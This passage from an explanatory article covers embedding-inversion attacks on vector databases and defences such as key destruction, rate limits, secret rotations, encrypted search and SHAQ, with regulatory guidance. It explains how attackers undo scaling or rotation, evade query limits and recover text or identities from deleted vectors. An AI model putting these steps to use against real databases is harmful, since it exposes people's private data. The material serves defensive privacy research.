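The researchers matched 99% of face embeddings from deleted photographs to the right person out of 158. They compared each one with labelled embeddings of the same people that were still in the database. This identifies the person in a deleted photograph but doesn't reconstruct the photograph.

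The attack needs little computation. One correction step gave almost the same ROUGE-L as 20 steps and took 31 milliseconds per record, so a single graphics card could process a million deleted vectors in under nine hours.

### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy called epoch key rotation, where "rotation" means replacing keys, not rotating vectors. When a user requests deletion, the system encrypts the user's vectors with a key unique to that user, destroys the key and creates a new one for later data. It also produces a signed record of the event for auditors.

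Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. But the encrypted vectors remained in the graph, and recall among the top ten results fell to 90.4%. An owner would still need to clean up the graph periodically.

ROUGE-L on the encrypted vectors was exactly zero, lower than for pure noise, which is probably an artefact. Random bytes read as a 32-bit floating-point number have a 1 in 256 chance of being infinite or invalid, so about 95% of encrypted vectors with 768 numbers would contain at least one such value and give the inverter no usable input. The case for encryption doesn't depend on this test, because without the key the encrypted bytes are indistinguishable from random ones, and a better inverter would not help.

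The protection has several limits:

- **Earlier copies:** The index needs readable vectors to search them, so a backup made before the deletion still contains them unencrypted. The paper acknowledges this. But its comparison gives the attacker an earlier copy only when testing an index rebuild, which makes rebuilding look useless. An owner could narrow the gap by encrypting each backup with a key that they can destroy later.
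- **Surviving keys:** The researchers found that SQLite, a common database program, can leave a deleted key readable on disk. They recommend keeping keys in separate, secure hardware. An attacker with full control of the computer could also read a key from memory before its destruction.
- **Proof:** The signed record shows that the owner's system reported a deletion. It can't show that nobody kept a copy of the key or the vectors.

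### Limiting queries and keeping the encoder private

Providers of commercial encoders limit how fast customers can send requests, but these limits have not prevented attacks. Elaasar and Lopes trained inverters on millions of embeddings from OpenAI's and Mistral's public services. They sent the texts to Mistral in batches of 100, and their software waited and retried whenever a request failed. The delays added between tens of minutes and a few hours to training runs that lasted days.

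A much stricter limit would slow some attacks more than others. If each customer could embed only 1,000 texts a day, collecting five million pairs for Vec2Text would take almost 14 years, but Zero2Text, which uses about 2,180 queries per text, could attack a new vector about every two days. An honest firm with a million documents would need almost three years to embed them. An attacker could also open many accounts to get around the limit. Limits don't protect a public encoder such as GTR-base, because anyone can run a copy.

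If an owner trains a private encoder and never returns its vectors to users, attackers cannot query it for vectors. They must then use a method such as ALGEN, which needs leaked text-vector pairs, or vec2vec, which needs many stolen vectors. Both have mostly recovered topics and scattered words. A private encoder therefore protects a document's exact wording but does much less to protect its subject.

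This protection weakens as more text-vector pairs leak. If a company keeps both text and vectors for recent documents but only vectors for older ones, a thief who takes the whole database can use the recent pairs to train an inverter for the older vectors. A customer of a shared system could also obtain pairs by uploading their own documents before stealing the vectors.

### Scaling and rotating the vectors

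A secret transformation is useful only if search still works afterwards. The simplest proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number *s*, which leaves all the angles between vectors unchanged. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out that an attacker can undo this by normalization, which means dividing each vector by its own length:

$$\frac{s\,e}{\|s\,e\|}=\frac{e}{\|e\|}\qquad\text{for } s>0$$

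With *s* = 5, the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 restores the original. Many encoders produce only vectors of length 1, so the attacker can recover the exact embedding by dividing the scaled vector by its length, without being given *s*.

Rotation hides more. The owner chooses a secret orthogonal matrix *T*, which turns or reflects all vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. For a query *q* and a document *d*,

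$$(Tq)\cdot(Td)=q^{\top}T^{\top}T\,d=q\cdot d$$

because *T*ᵀ*T* is the identity matrix. Every document gets the same score as before, so search results don't change at all. For example, a quarter turn changes the invented vectors for the two train sentences from (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is still 0.96, but an inverter trained on the original vectors would misread both.

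Chakraborttii and colleagues applied a random rotation *T* to 500 deleted embeddings. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L fell from 21% to 7%, the same as for vectors destroyed by noise, so the inverter recovered practically nothing. They then assumed that the attacker had found *T* in the server's configuration files. Applying *T*ᵀ reversed the rotation and raised ROUGE-L to 22%, about the same as with no defence.

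The test shows that *T* must not be stored on the server that holds the vectors. Rotation may still work if the owner keeps *T* on their own computer and rotates each query before sending it.

Even then, an attacker may be able to work out *T*. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses rotation to protect the latent codes that a language model processes in split inference. It notes that rotation blocks direct matching against known vectors but not attacks that first learn the mapping between the rotated and original spaces.

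For a public encoder, known documents make this easy. Suppose the rows of *E* are the ordinary embeddings of 768 known texts, and the rows of *E′* are their rotated embeddings from the stolen database. Then *E′* = *ET*ᵀ, and if the rows of *E* are linearly independent,

$$T^{\top}=E^{-1}E'$$

The attacker can now undo the rotation for every other vector and run Vec2Text with no loss of accuracy. The recovered rotation is exact, whereas ALGEN can only approximate the relationship between two different encoders. An attacker without known texts could try vec2vec's approach, which relies on similarities between vectors. A rotation preserves these similarities exactly, so rotated vectors should be easier to match than vectors from a different encoder.

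*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) tries to remove this weakness with CAPRISE, an encryption scheme that lets a server compare an encrypted query's distances to the stored vectors but hides how the stored vectors relate to one another. The paper presents CAPRISE as an alternative that requires less computation than full encryption. The scheme is designed to resist both Vec2Text and analysis of the vectors. The server must still learn which documents are closest to each query, so over many queries it could infer that documents that often appear together are related.

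### Searching encrypted vectors

Homomorphic encryption offers stronger protection because the server calculates similarities without decrypting anything. Only the client has the secret key, so a thief who copies the server's database can't decrypt the vectors to invert them.

*PRAG* (2026) describes how a server can organize vectors that it can't read. The client uploads encrypted vectors, along with keys that allow calculations on them but not decryption. The server groups similar vectors by repeatedly calculating the encrypted similarity between each vector and the centre of each group. Because comparisons are difficult under this kind of encryption, PRAG uses polynomials to approximate how strongly each vector belongs to each group, instead of assigning it to the closest centre as ordinary grouping would. The server then builds an encrypted HNSW graph within each group and returns the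 encrypted centres to the client, which decrypts them.

Calculations on encrypted numbers are far slower than ordinary ones. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that an earlier fully homomorphic scheme took nearly two days to answer one query over 4,096 items, or about 40 seconds per item. Newer methods avoid some of this work, but *GoldenRetriever* (July 2026) still evaluated encrypted search on small sets of candidate documents because searching the full collections would have taken too much computation. Encrypted search may suit a small, highly sensitive archive, but these tests don't show that it is practical for millions of documents.

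### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, from September 2026, proposes withholding document embeddings entirely. In its method, SHAQ, a language model reads each document and writes ten short queries that a user might type to find it. For an abstract about a gene's role in a blood cancer, one query is about whether higher activity of the gene reduces tumours. The system embeds the ten queries, shuffles them with those from other documents and stores them in place of the document's own embedding. It also keeps a list that links each query to its document, so when a user's question resembles a stored query, the system returns the linked document.

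The researchers tested SHAQ on ten search collections, with GTR-base as the encoder and Vec2Text as the inverter. They cut every document to 32 tokens to suit the inverter. The table shows averages across the collections, with ROUGE-1 and BLEU measured against the original document.

| Defence | Search quality (nDCG@10) | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 91% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.43 | 40% | 6% |
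| SHAQ, ordinary attack | 0.42 | 27% | 2% |
| SHAQ, adaptive attack | 0.42 | 34% | 8% |

SHAQ reduced the overlap more than noise did and lowered search quality slightly on average. The loss was largest on collections where the task is to match an argument or a question with a similar text. On full-length scientific abstracts, SHAQ improved search quality from 0.59 to 0.65, but the researchers did not test attacks on documents of that length.

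Starting from one stored vector, the adaptive attacker finds the nine most similar ones, inverts all ten and asks the same language model to reconstruct the document. The attack often fails to gather the right queries, because the ten queries for one document cover different aspects of it and may be closer to queries for other documents. But the attacker in this test doesn't have the list linking queries to documents. A thief who stole that list along with the vectors could skip the hardest step, so an owner should store the two separately.

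SHAQ doesn't make embeddings harder to invert. The queries had an average ROUGE-1 of 28% with their documents, almost the same as the reconstructions. This suggests that Vec2Text recovers much of each query, and that the reconstructions score low mainly because one query contains little of the document. Together, the ten queries contained about 65% of a document's tokens.

Word overlap is therefore a poor guide to how much sensitive information SHAQ protects. If doctors need to find a note by searching for a patient's name and illness, at least one stored query probably has to mention them. An attacker who recovered that query would learn the most damaging part of the note, even if the query shared few words with the full note. The researchers did not measure how often names or other sensitive details survived.

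SHAQ also requires ten vectors per document instead of one. If each vector has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, a million documents would take up about 31 gigabytes instead of 3. The owner must run every document through a language model, which had 32 billion parameters in the experiments. Using an outside provider for this step would reveal the full text to that provider.

### Official guidance on stored embeddings

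OWASP warns in its 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings that poor access control can expose embeddings containing sensitive information. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP also lists inversion as a threat. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth out of ten. They ranked eighth in 2025, but the drop means only that OWASP gave other risks higher priority. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the category's scope as unchanged.

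Germany's data-protection authorities address vector databases in more detail in guidance on retrieval-augmented generation, which their joint conference, the DSK, published in October 2025. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) states that an organization needs a legal basis to embed personal data and store the results in a vector database. People also have rights of access, correction and erasure over their personal data in the database. The guidance recommends limiting each user's access by role and separating data that serve different purposes. Bavaria's data-protection commissioner, BayLfD, also states that data-protection law covers converting personal data into vectors.

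The DSK guidance does not mention embedding inversion. In its main example, the database stores the text passages alongside their vectors, so it contains personal data whether or not anyone can invert the vectors. The guidance doesn't settle whether a vector stored without its text is also personal data. Experiments have recovered names from vectors alone, which is a strong reason to treat these vectors as personal data.

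DSK also calls deletion straightforward, because the operator can find and delete individual entries in the database. The ChromaDB test shows that deleting an entry may only stop the database from returning it, without erasing the data. An organization that relies on this guidance to meet an erasure request should check what remains in the index files and backups.
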